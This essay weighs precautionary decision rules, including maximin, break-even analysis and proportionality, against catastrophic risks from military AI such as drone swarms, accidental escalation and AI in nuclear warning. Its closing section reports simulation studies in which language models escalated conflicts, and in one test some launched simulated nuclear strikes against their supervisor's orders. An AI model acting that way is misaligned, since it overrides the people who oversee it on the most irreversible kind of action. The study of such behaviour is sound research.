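In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt that slowing AI should be the main defence. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, attempts to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation will eventually fail, and societies need resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They call resilience the most neglected defence and say it "must become central".

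Their position builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor likened AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI's effects to arrive more gradually than its capabilities because people and organisations change slowly. They think the industry's strongest critics overlook this by focusing on slowing progress in capabilities. They accept that a slower pace can provide valuable time, but object when protecting the status quo becomes a goal in itself, citing resistance to self-driving cars as an example.

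Restrictions on AI can also create fragility. If a licensing system left most of the world relying on two or three approved models, a hidden flaw in one of them would affect far more people at once, just as a blight does more damage in a country that grows only one kind of potato.

Resilience is not a complete answer, because it presupposes survival. Hospitals, backups and spare factories help people recover, but there is no recovery after ruin in Taleb's sense. Some of the same measures can also stop a harm from growing. Health officials who detect an outbreak early and isolate the patients may prevent a pandemic, which lowers the *p* in the formula. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) combines precaution and resilience in a plan for American biosecurity, which covers the screening of synthetic DNA orders and the governance of biological AI tools as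 well as outbreak detection, emergency response and stronger supply chains.

The restraint still needed depends on how well the defences would work against a particular harm. Kapoor and his co-authors have a good case for most cyberattacks, because defenders can repair their systems and restore lost data. Their case is much weaker for a nuclear exchange that begins with a false alarm. Better shelters and food reserves would save some lives, but governments would still have to keep the software from starting the exchange.

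## Tests for when a possible catastrophe justifies precaution

When a government suspects that a technology could cause a catastrophe but cannot say how likely that is, Thierer would look for features such as irreversibility, and Taleb would look for harm that could spread without limit. Officials cannot use either approach to determine how burdensome a restriction can be before it stops being worthwhile. Several philosophers and legal scholars have tried to answer that question, mostly by working out when it makes sense to judge a choice by its worst outcome.

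### Maximin and Rawls's three conditions

Maximin, which judges each option only by its worst outcome, is attractive when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. An example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* shows that it is far too cautious as a general rule. The numbers in the example stand for how good each outcome is.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
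|---|---|---|
| Option A | 7 | 6 |
| Option B | 15 | 5 |

Maximin selects option A because its worst result is 6 and option B's is 5. Most people would choose B, risking the loss of one point for the chance to gain eight. If they also knew that scenario 1 was 99 percent likely, choosing A would be absurd.

The American philosopher John Rawls made maximin famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing whether they would be rich or poor in it, and argued that they would protect themselves against the worst position. He did not recommend maximin for every decision. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes the three conditions under which Rawls thought it plausible:

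- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The chooser "cares very little, if anything" for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The rejected options could lead to outcomes that "one can hardly accept".

Rawls thought the conditions worked best in combination, and he called maximin a rule of thumb for special circumstances.

Letting a machine decide on a nuclear launch comes close to meeting all three tests. Nobody knows how often such a machine would launch by mistake, the worst case is a nuclear war, and Zając has argued that none of the usual reasons for autonomy apply to nuclear arms. The automatic gun that protects a warship from missiles fails the test that people care little about the gains they would give up, because a navy without it could lose ships and their crews.

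### Gardiner's two gambles

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned Rawls's conditions into a version of the precautionary principle. He began with a choice between two gambles. In the first, you either receive $100 or get shot. In the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours the second gamble because its worst outcome is less bad. That seems right if you have no idea of the odds, since the extra $50 is not worth the chance of dying.

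The example depends on not knowing the odds. Sunstein points out that the $100 gamble might be better if it had a 99.99999 percent chance of paying out. The example also depends on the prize being small. If the first gamble offered a cure for a fatal disease, a patient might reasonably take it.

Gardiner added the condition that the threat must be "realistic", to keep invented horror stories from blocking a technology. Sunstein finds this slightly puzzling, because officials who dismiss a threat as unrealistic have in effect given it a very low probability. The philosopher David Resnik suggests a way to avoid this problem. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he judges whether a threat is plausible by the scientific arguments for it, such as precedents, analogies and how well it fits existing knowledge. An accidental war between two autonomous fleets would pass this test,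 because one can describe how a false alarm might start it. Officials must still decide how good the arguments need to be.

The main objection to Gardiner's rule is that it covers only easy cases. Sunstein says that if people could remove a possible catastrophe for $1, they might as well pay. Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that the rule applies when the precaution is cheap and certain to prevent the catastrophe, and that many other decision rules then recommend the same thing. Their agreement therefore does little to show which rule to follow when the precaution is expensive or unreliable.

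Gardiner thought his rule covered climate change because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein disagrees, because he expects that following maximin would lead to much higher energy prices and more unemployment and poverty. They disagree about how much people would have to give up, as do Arkin and the campaigners over autonomous weapons. A permanent ban does not meet Rawls's condition about small gains if autonomous weapons would one day spare many civilians, but it might if remotely piloted drones could do nearly as well.

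One could relax the condition that the gains be small. The economist Jonathan Aldred suggests that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could compensate for them. But the test then depends almost entirely on which outcomes are that bad, and losing a war may qualify as much as starting one by accident.

### Is the probability ever really unknown?

Rawls's condition about probabilities has critics. In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) called "deep uncertainty", another term for Knightian uncertainty, an incoherent concept in practical policymaking. He proposed that US agencies weigh costs and benefits even for possible catastrophes such as a pandemic or an AI disaster.

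His argument follows the economist Milton Friedman. People may say they can't put a number on the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but they still take the train, so they must think the chance is tiny. Officials also have to choose, because doing nothing is a choice. Some decision theorists add that people who refuse to keep consistent probabilities can be led into a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

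Sunstein answers that people's choices reveal their beliefs, but those beliefs may have no basis in evidence. His two Labradors also behave as if they had estimated the danger from cars and strangers. He imagines an urn of 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions, where drawing a blue ball wins $1,000 and drawing a green one loses $1,000. You can decide whether to draw, but nobody can learn the proportions from your decision. He thinks the chance that AI will do "horrific harm" within 50 years is unknown in the same way, and asks on what basis anyone could choose between 10 percent and 60 percent.

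Sunstein's argument is stronger, but he concedes that complete ignorance of the odds is "pretty rare". More often, experts can agree on a range for the chance of a catastrophe, such as 1 to 5 percent, but cannot say where in that range it falls. He calls this bounded uncertainty. Phillips-Robins concedes that calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss are unreliable, so he wants agencies to justify their decisions in words as well as numbers. In practice, the two would often ask an agency for much the same analysis.

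### Sunstein's two principles

Sunstein is best known for attacking strong precaution, but in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) he defended two narrower principles, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle and the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle.

The principle for irreversible harm borrows from finance the idea of an option, which is a right to make a decision later that people pay to hold. Under this principle, when a harm would be irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should give up something to keep the ability to prevent it. With a moratorium on a new weapon, the army goes without the weapon's benefits for some years so that the government can still decide against it. A city that admits fifty delivery robots before it admits fifty thousand also keeps the ability to decide later, but it gives up less because it gets some of the benefits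 while it waits.

Postponing a decision with a moratorium is worthwhile only if people will know more when they come to decide. If engineers use the moratorium to test weapons in realistic conditions, the delay may be justified. But if they can learn how the weapons fail only by using them in war, as the campaigners feared in 2013, the moratorium may end without anyone having learned more. That would be a reason to make it permanent or never to start it, depending on how bad the failure could be.

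Precaution can also cause irreversible harm. If a sailor dies because a moratorium kept an automatic gun off his ship, ending the moratorium does not undo his death. "Irreversible" is also less precise than it looks. A review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* notes that Steel seems to use the word for damage from which recovery takes a long time, and asks how long recovery must take to qualify.

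*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) recommends special precautions against the worst case and gives three reasons for them. People sometimes fail to grasp how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is, politicians put off precautions with immediate costs and distant benefits, and sometimes nobody knows the probabilities. Only the last reason depends on Knightian uncertainty, so the other two would apply even if an expert could calculate the odds exactly.

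Neither principle has a natural threshold for "catastrophic". Phillips-Robins reserves the word for threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. He also cites a scholar who would exclude a disaster that killed ten thousand and include one that killed ten million, leaving a wide gap between them. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government act over 50 deaths or serious injuries. All these thresholds can make sense if the remedies differ. A state might require a safety test to prevent 50 deaths but reserve an indefinite ban for a much worse threat.

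### What maximin can cost

In his 2024 article, Sunstein argues that eliminating the worst case causes serious problems when it imposes heavy costs and risks, gives up large benefits, or creates uncertain risks of its own.

Precautions may cost too much together even if each one is affordable. Sunstein imagines a society that faces ten or twenty possible catastrophes of unknown probability and as many lesser hazards, some with a 90 percent chance of happening. Under maximin, it would spend first on the catastrophes, and after dealing with one it might have nothing left for the hazards that were almost certain to happen.

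For lost benefits, Sunstein gives the example of a technology that might produce $2 billion a year in net benefits or might lose $10 million. Maximin would ban it, because the worst outcome of allowing it is a $10 million loss, while a ban gains and loses nothing. Few people would agree, because $10 million is a tolerable loss and $2 billion a year is a lot to give up. He suggests that in such cases officials might do better with maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome.

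A precaution creates uncertain risks when it removes something that would have protected people. Banning an AI system that finds software flaws would keep it from attackers, but might also leave defenders unaware of flaws that someone else later exploits. It may be impossible to estimate the probability of either danger.

Sunstein proposes that officials ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. They can often answer both questions roughly without any probabilities, as in the $2 billion example. If the worst case is far worse than the alternatives and they would lose little by avoiding it, maximin is sensible. He does not insist on proof, and thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and it would be unwise to wait and learn. He adds, "if we end up taking too many precautions,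 well, so be it."

### A break-even calculation

Break-even analysis gives a more exact answer when officials have at least some idea of the odds. They calculate how much a restriction would have to reduce the probability of a catastrophe to be worth the cost, instead of estimating the probability itself.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a restriction forgoes 500 lives a year, because the technology would otherwise have saved that many people. Let *H* be the number of deaths if the feared disaster happens, and *d* the amount by which the restriction cuts its probability in any one year. The restriction saves *d* × *H* lives a year on average, so it pays when:

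*d* × *H* > 500, or *d* > 500 / *H*

| Deaths in the disaster | The restriction pays if it cuts the yearly probability by |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | More than 0.05 percentage points (1 in 2,000) |
| 100,000 | More than 0.5 percentage points (1 in 200) |
| 100 | Never, since it would need a cut of 500 percentage points |

The figures refer to how much a restriction reduces the yearly probability of a disaster, not to the probability itself. A restriction that halved the probability of a disaster with a million deaths would pass the test only if that probability were above 0.1 percent a year without the restriction. If the restriction reduced the probability by only a tenth, perhaps because some developers ignored it, the probability would have to be above 0.5 percent.

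The disaster with 100 deaths does not justify the restriction at any probability. Even if the disaster were certain to happen every year and the restriction certain to prevent it, the restriction would save 100 people but lead to 500 other deaths. For local harms, then, officials can sometimes reject a restriction without knowing any probabilities. Rejecting it would not justify ignoring the harm, because a different rule might prevent the harm and lead to only five deaths.

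The calculation is also useful when experts can give only a range. Suppose they agreed that the restriction would cut the yearly probability by 0.1 to 2 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the restriction's benefits would exceed its costs anywhere in that range. If it would kill 100,000, they might or might not, because the break-even point of 0.5 percentage points falls inside the range. In one of Sunstein's examples, a regulation costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. It should obviously go ahead, although nobody can say which benefit is most likely.

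All this gives every death equal weight. A regulator who counted each death in a catastrophe double would halve the required reduction, but should disclose the weighting. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the restriction rested on evidence or on the weighting.

### When no one can give a number

Break-even analysis stops working when the experts can't agree on a useful range. Suppose they say the restriction might reduce the yearly probability of catastrophe by anything from zero to 50 percentage points. The break-even points for a million deaths and for 100,000 deaths both fall inside that range, so the analysis can't show whether the restriction is justified in either case.

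One old response is to treat every possibility as equally likely, a rule called the Principle of Insufficient Reason. Sunstein considers it essentially arbitrary. Its results depend on how the possibilities are divided. If they are "war" and "no war", the rule gives war a probability of one half. Splitting war into "nuclear war" and "conventional war" makes three possibilities and raises the probability of war to two thirds, even though nobody has learned anything new about the danger.

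Maximin gives an answer in the illustration if the restriction is sure to prevent the disaster. The worst outcome is 500 deaths a year with the restriction and the disaster without it, so maximin favours the restriction whenever the disaster would kill more than 500 people. It would justify the certain loss of 500 lives to avoid a possible loss of 501, even if the real probability were one in a billion. Gardiner's version avoids this absurd result because it applies only when the gain given up is one that people should care little about, and saving 500 lives a year is not such a gain. For the same reason, it gives no recommendation about a possible loss of a million lives.

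Other rules that need no probabilities set different thresholds. Minimax regret defines the regret of a choice as how much worse it turns out than the best choice in hindsight, and selects the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. If the government restricts the technology and there was never any danger, its regret is 500 deaths. If it permits the technology and the disaster happens, its regret is *H* − 500 deaths, because 500 people would have died under the restriction anyway. Minimax regret therefore favours the restriction only when the disaster would kill more than 1,000 people, so the two rules disagree when it would kill 700.

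Maximin and minimax regret also give different answers in an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which officials can add iron acetate to a dying lake. The chemical might save the lake, but it would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Maximin favours leaving the lake alone, because the worst outcome is to lose the lake and harm the animals too. Minimax regret favours adding the chemical, because the officials' greatest regret would be to lose a lake they could have saved. Hansson thinks maximin is the truly precautionary rule, while other writers prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits people give up.

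An official who cannot estimate the probability still has to choose a rule, and the choice depends on how much weight to give losses that might never happen. For a million deaths, the two rules lead to the same decision on the restriction. Phillips-Robins would object that neither rule distinguishes a serious danger from a remote one, and the one-in-a-billion case supports this objection.

### Matching the remedy to the threat

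Steel focuses more on the precaution than on the threat. Critics such as Sunstein say that strong precaution contradicts itself, because regulation can also do harm. Steel's answer is proportionality, which has two requirements. Consistency means that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also condemn it. Efficiency means that, among the precautions that pass the consistency test, a government should prefer the less costly.

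The rule "if an activity might possibly cause a catastrophe, ban it" can contradict itself. A government could use it to ban all military AI, but the rule would also prohibit that ban, because the ban might possibly lead to defeat by a brutal enemy, which would also be a catastrophe. Steel's own example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Precaution can't justify that war if no version of the precautionary principle can consistently recommend a pre-emptive war.

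The usual reply is to ignore dangers below some minimum level of evidence. Steel finds this inadequate because evidence that the precaution would cause harm may meet the same minimum. He instead adjusts the rule to each case by having officials first decide what harm they want to prevent, then look for the least demanding standard of evidence under which the rule does not prohibit the precaution itself. He argues that a carbon tax to limit climate change passes this test because it would reduce the world's economic output by an estimated 1 to 3.5 percent by 2050, which is expensive but not catastrophic, whereas severe warming could be catastrophic.

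Under this approach, limiting how many shots a ship's autonomous weapons may fire is easier to justify than banning the weapons. A limit still lets the ship defend itself, so it is less likely than a ban to cause a disaster of its own. Its smaller burden also makes it more efficient than a ban, but only if it does enough to prevent an accidental war.

The economist Alan Randall similarly proposes that stronger evidence and more serious threats call for stronger remedies. He adds that a remedy should produce information where it can. If a restriction is likely to show whether the danger is real, he would require less evidence before imposing it. A trial of fifty robots has this advantage over a ban because it can produce accident reports.

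The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews worries that Steel's approach would count the same harm two or three times. Steel would let concern for public health influence both how scientists judge the evidence and how regulators respond to it. A cautious scientist might then give a high estimate of a danger, and a cautious regulator, unaware of this, might add another margin of safety. Scientists could reduce the problem by reporting how much caution their estimates already include.

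European law already contains a test much like Steel's. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain that an EU measure must be suitable for its purpose, necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would work as well, and balanced, so that its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. They apply these requirements to the safety tests that the EU's AI Act requires of the most advanced general-purpose models, and suggest starting with cheap tests. If a model plainly fails an easy version of a task, such as finding a flaw in software after someone has pointed to the faulty lines, it is unlikely to succeed in a real attack. If it passes, the regulator can demand more realistic and expensive tests until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk.

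This is precaution by stages, and it suits dangers that tests can reveal, unlike an accidental clash between two armies' weapons.

### A graded matrix for autonomous weapons

*A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, proposes a graded scale, whereas most of these tests give a yes or no. It adapts a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to assess a weapon by the hazard it poses, the people and things exposed to it, how vulnerable those people and things are, and what safeguards exist. For example, a large payload and a long range increase the hazard, and a remote shut-off lowers the risk. Assessors use these factors to judge how severe and how likely a harm would be, then combine the two judgments in a matrix to get a rating.

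| Severity | 0–20% likely | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

The ratings could lead to anything from a voluntary code of conduct to a complete prohibition. This lets a regulator treat a supervised gun on a warship differently from an attack drone in a town, which is hard to do under a single rule for all autonomous weapons.

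However, the matrix is a poor guide to catastrophes. It rates a "major" harm as "low" if its likelihood is 20 percent or less, so probabilities of 0.1 percent and 19 percent get the same rating. In the break-even example, by contrast, cutting the probability of a million deaths by just over 0.05 percentage points would justify giving up 500 lives a year. The matrix also has no row above "major", so a disaster that killed a million people could share a row with one that killed far fewer.

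Blanchard and colleagues partly correct for this by considering how much the assessors know. A mistake judged unlikely on weak evidence may deserve the same risk rating as a more likely one judged on strong evidence. For an accidental war, this could move a "major" harm from the first column to the second, raising its rating from "low" to "high". Ignorance then becomes a reason for more caution, as the precautionary principle requires, but does not automatically lead to a ban.

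They also count excessive regulation as a risk, because it could prevent the use of weapons that would comply with the law of war better than soldiers do. They would set the final limits by weighing how far a weapon interferes with principles such as protecting civilians against how much a state needs the weapon. They decline to put numbers on these principles, since states have not agreed on any, and they leave the decision to a forum of governments, armies, humanitarian organisations and others. They describe the matrix as a starting point and admit that two assessors could rate the same weapon differently. A finer scale at the low end, with separate columns for 1 percent and 0.01 percent, would make the matrix more useful for rare disasters, provided assessors could distinguish between such small probabilities.

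### When either choice could end in disaster

Maximin works in Gardiner's gambles because one of them is safe. Governments often have no such option. A state that fields autonomous weapons might start an accidental war, and one that gives them up might fall behind a rival and lose a deliberate one. Suppose that the worst outcome is a million deaths either way:

| | Worst outcome |
|---|---|
| Field the weapons | Accidental war, 1,000,000 deaths |
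| Give them up | Defeat in a war, 1,000,000 deaths |

The worst outcomes are equal, so maximin gives no answer. If the estimated deaths in the accidental war rose to 1,100,000, maximin would favour giving up the weapons, and a small revision the other way would make it favour keeping them. Nobody can estimate the deaths in an imaginary war that closely, so the decision would depend on guesswork. Maximin would also ignore the more important question of whether one war is much more likely than the other.

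The other tests do no better here. Rawls's and Gardiner's conditions apply only when caution guarantees an acceptable minimum, and here it does not. Steel's consistency test would reject any rule that forbade both choices. The philosopher Martin Peterson has described a version of precaution that rules out every option with some chance of catastrophe, but here that would leave no options.

Amending the rule to prefer whichever option is less likely to end in catastrophe also creates problems, as Rush Stewart (not the Richard Stewart who listed four forms of precaution) shows in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024). Building on a proof by Peterson, he considers a rule under which an option is unacceptable if it is more likely to be catastrophic than the alternative, and both options are acceptable if they are equally likely to be catastrophic.

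If two policies carry the same chance of a catastrophic war but one is more likely to save lives in peacetime, the rule permits either. Common sense permits only the one more likely to save lives, because making a good result likelier, with everything else unchanged, should make a policy better. A defender of precaution could drop the part of the rule about equally likely catastrophes, but Stewart also proves a conflict for a version without it, using other assumptions. His proofs allow for cases in which people can't compare some of the probabilities or values at stake, so appealing to deep uncertainty does not automatically resolve the conflict.

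The proofs apply to precaution as a complete method for ranking options. A government can still give extra weight to catastrophes, or use precaution to narrow its choices before comparing the rest. Stewart mentions slowing down AI research as a real case of the difficulty. Slowing down might help prevent human extinction, or it might delay large improvements in the lives of millions. The delay would be less bad than extinction, so maximin would favour slowing down, but only if slowing down carried no chance of extinction itself. That condition fails if faster research might have prevented some other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic.

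Officials in this position have to compare the two dangers using ranges and rough judgements about which is more likely. They can also look for measures that reduce one danger without adding much to the other. A navy that requires a person's approval before its weapons return fire makes an accidental war less likely, but it also responds more slowly to a real attack. Whether the requirement is worthwhile depends on how long approval takes and how long the ship has to respond, both of which its engineers can measure.

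## Whether military AI could cause a catastrophe

Officials can't apply any of these tests without an explanation of how the catastrophe would happen. Writers on military AI offer three main ones: cheap autonomous drones might kill enormous numbers of people, automated systems might draw two states into a war that neither wanted, or the same fault might affect an entire force.

These writers also differ on how many deaths make a catastrophe. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) counts only events that kill at least a million people, across several regions of the world, over a period of minutes to several years. A drone attack that killed 100,000 people in one city would not qualify.

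### How one person could direct thousands of drones

The typical small attack drone in Ukraine is an FPV ("first-person view") drone, which a pilot flies into the target while watching through its camera. An army attacking with 10,000 of them at once would need about 10,000 pilots and as many working radio links. If software could find and strike the targets, one person could launch all 10,000. The size of the attack would then depend on the supply of drones rather than the number of willing pilots.

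The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, calls small autonomous drones "a new category of weapons of mass destruction". Jones (2020), in *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, explained that a small group could do disproportionate harm without the expensive supply chains that only leading military powers can afford. Unlike a bomb, the drones could also select victims by age, gender or ethnicity.

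Maas and colleagues quote Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, as saying that drone swarms (groups of drones that coordinate with one another) could do as much damage as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though not as much as the largest hydrogen bombs. The Hiroshima bomb killed at least 140,000 people, and the Nagasaki bomb killed at least 74,000.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre has estimated the price of such an attack. He assumes that a drone costs $100 and that half of them succeed, so 100,000 casualties would take 200,000 drones, or $20 million. He doubles this to $40 million to allow for delivery. An American Minuteman III nuclear missile costs $33.5 million without its warheads. Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms might be somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, but easier to get, because they need no enriched uranium or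 controlled toxins.

They still thought swarms were unlikely to kill a million people in the near future. They doubted that factories could make enough of them, since the defence publisher Janes had estimated in 2019 that the world would buy only about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. Insect-sized drones might be easier to produce in bulk, but they could hardly carry a lethal charge any distance. Terrorists would struggle to prepare such an attack without anyone noticing. A state that wanted to kill a million people might already have nuclear weapons.

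### Production and casualties in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has largely removed the doubt about whether factories could make enough drones for a mass attack. Ukraine's defence minister expected the country's forces to receive 3 million FPV drones in 2025, nearly two and a half times as many as in 2024, according to Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine*. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) put capacity at more than 8 million a year across more than 160 companies. On Aguirre's assumptions, an attack with a million casualties would take 2 million drones, about three months' production at that capacity.

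Outsiders would also find it hard to cut off the supply of parts. Investigators have identified 705 components, such as processors, memory and sensors, that help run AI in Russian drones. More than half came from companies headquartered in the United States, and most were ordinary commercial electronics, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

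Drones now cause most of the casualties in the war in Ukraine. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, attributed 70 to 80 percent of Russia's killed and wounded to them, and in 2026 the Kyiv Independent put their share of all battlefield casualties at around 80 percent. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that drones accounted for 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas 2026). Ukraine counted 16,262 drone hits in July 2025 and 33,019 in December, and its Unmanned Systems Forces plan to hit 50,000 to 60,000 Russian troops a month in 2026, according to UNITED24 Media.

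Most of these numbers come from one side in the war, and they reflect how many drones it takes to hit somebody as well as how deadly drones are. Ukraine counted about 133,000 hits in the second half of 2025. If half of that year's 3 million FPVs arrived in those six months, it had roughly eleven new drones for every hit it recorded, compared with the two that Aguirre assumed. The comparison is rough, because some of the drones attacked vehicles or buildings, some stayed in storage, and other types of drone contributed to the hits. Soldiers also hide, spread out and jam radio signals, whereas people in an unprepared city would be much easier targets. But once the victims had learned to defend themselves, an attacker would probably need far more drones than Aguirre assumed.

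### How many drones choose their own targets?

The casualty figures are weak evidence about autonomy because people still fly most of the drones (Hunder, *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*, Reuters, 2026). Nobody seems to have published a current figure for the share of the whole drone force that uses AI guidance, and the latest overall figure is for drones ordered in 2024. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukraine ordered nearly 2 million drones that year and that only about 10,000 of them, or half a percent, definitely used AI guidance, though the true number may have been much higher.

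That guidance usually covered only the last 100 to 1,000 metres. The pilot picks a target, and if jamming then cuts the radio link, the software steers the drone the rest of the way. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. But the software does not let one person direct a thousand drones, because somebody still has to choose each target.

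AI guidance has since spread quickly. According to the newsletter Trench Art, it reached short-range FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and medium-range drones in 2026. The best recent evidence concerns the Hornet, an American-made drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres that can detect, track and attack targets by itself. A defence source told Janes that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in three months, and that most of those strikes used AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). Both claims rest on this one source, who did not explain how far people had narrowed down the targets before launch.

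Russia is also developing attack drones that identify and select their own targets. According to Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, Ukrainian forces intercepted one, the V2U, in October 2025, and Russia unveiled another, the Geran-4, in 2026.

Yet Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* concluded from more than a dozen interviews that nobody has a fully autonomous weapon. Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Euromaidan Press meant a single machine that navigates, detects, selects and strikes without a pilot. A drone that flies a route drawn by a human and then picks a vehicle at the end of it would not qualify, but it would still be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Swarms are further off. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reports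 that Ukrainian units have flown more than a hundred missions with software that lets a group of drones determine which of them strikes first, but that developers have found true swarms harder to build than they expected.

Armies have other ways to defeat jamming. Some drones trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands without any radio signal. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported that these made up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard was using in September 2026, up from about a fifth. Each one still needs a pilot, so cables let an army fly drones under jamming but don't let one person launch thousands of them. Ukraine also wants autonomy because it is short of soldiers, and cables don't solve that problem. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous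 drones could be operating on one battlefield within a few years.

The strongest remaining doubts about a drone massacre are therefore about delivery and motive. The attacker would have to bring a million or more drones within range of crowds, and people would start shooting them down, hanging nets and staying indoors. Unlike viruses, drones do not replicate, so the killing would stop when the supply ran out. A terrorist group could kill many people with drones but would have great trouble assembling that many in secret.

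Those obstacles are much smaller for a government that attacks its own population. It already controls the territory, the victims have few defences, and software that sorts people by appearance would help it target one ethnic group. Maas and colleagues mention genocide and mass repression only briefly, as cases that need more research, but these may be the most plausible ways for cheap autonomous drones to cause mass death.

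### Faster than anyone can intervene

Autonomous weapons might start a war by accident. Suppose two rival states patrol the same strait with armed drones that return fire automatically. One drone mistakes a flare for a missile launch and shoots at the ship that released it. The other side's drones detect the shot and fire back within seconds. The first side's software detects a real attack and sends in the rest of its drones. After the initial mistake, every machine works as its programmers intended, and the battle is half over by the time officers on both sides learn about it.

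Jones adds that armies will deliberately make their weapons hard to predict, because an enemy can defeat predictable ones. If so, the unpredictability that protects a drone in combat also makes an accidental clash harder to foresee or stop.

Armies have a reason to speed up decisions as well as weapons. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told Hunder that he expects a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years, in which networks of AI recommend decisions at every level from front-line units to strategic command. Ukraine's principle is to keep a human in the loop on combat decisions, but Tsvok said that AI could eventually become faster than people, who would then slow decisions down. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, thinks such systems may already be taking the lead in combat decisions by 2027, according to *How AI drones are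 influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026).

A clash between drones at sea would become a catastrophe only if somebody escalated it into a major war. Political leaders would normally have hours or days to refuse to escalate, but much less time if nuclear weapons were involved.

### AI in nuclear warning and command

A long-range nuclear missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and one fired from a nearby submarine takes less. Within that time, officers have to detect the launch, decide whether it is real and brief a leader, who has to choose a response. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles.

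AI could mislead an officer in Petrov's position. Engineers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack, so they have to train a warning system on simulated attacks. The system might classify an unusual but harmless signal as an attack and report it with high confidence. Petrov could distrust the satellites because he had his own idea of what an attack would look like. An officer whose radar, satellite and intelligence reports have all passed through the same AI system may have nothing independent to compare them with.

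AI could also rush a leader's decision. If a system produces a list of targets and options two minutes after an alarm, advisers may feel pressure to pick one before the missiles land. But finishing the analysis in two minutes instead of ten could also leave eight more minutes to check whether the alarm is real. The effect depends on how governments design their procedures, and they keep most of the details secret.

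Maas and colleagues argue that combining AI with nuclear weapons has significantly more potential to cause a global catastrophe than autonomous weapons do. They outline six scenarios in which AI used in, around or against nuclear forces might make escalation more likely. None of these requires a new arsenal, since a single existing warhead could kill hundreds of thousands of people. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use these weapons, but a human who makes the final choice may still rely on AI to assess the situation and list the options.

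### Crisis simulations with language models

Defence ministries have begun to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for analysis, so some of that advice might come from them. In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues put five such models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of imaginary countries in simulations that involved invasions and cyberattacks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models escalated at first by a statistically significant amount. Violent actions were less common than peaceful ones, but most of the models produced rare outliers, including nuclear strikes. In a 2025 test of twelve newer models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the danger.

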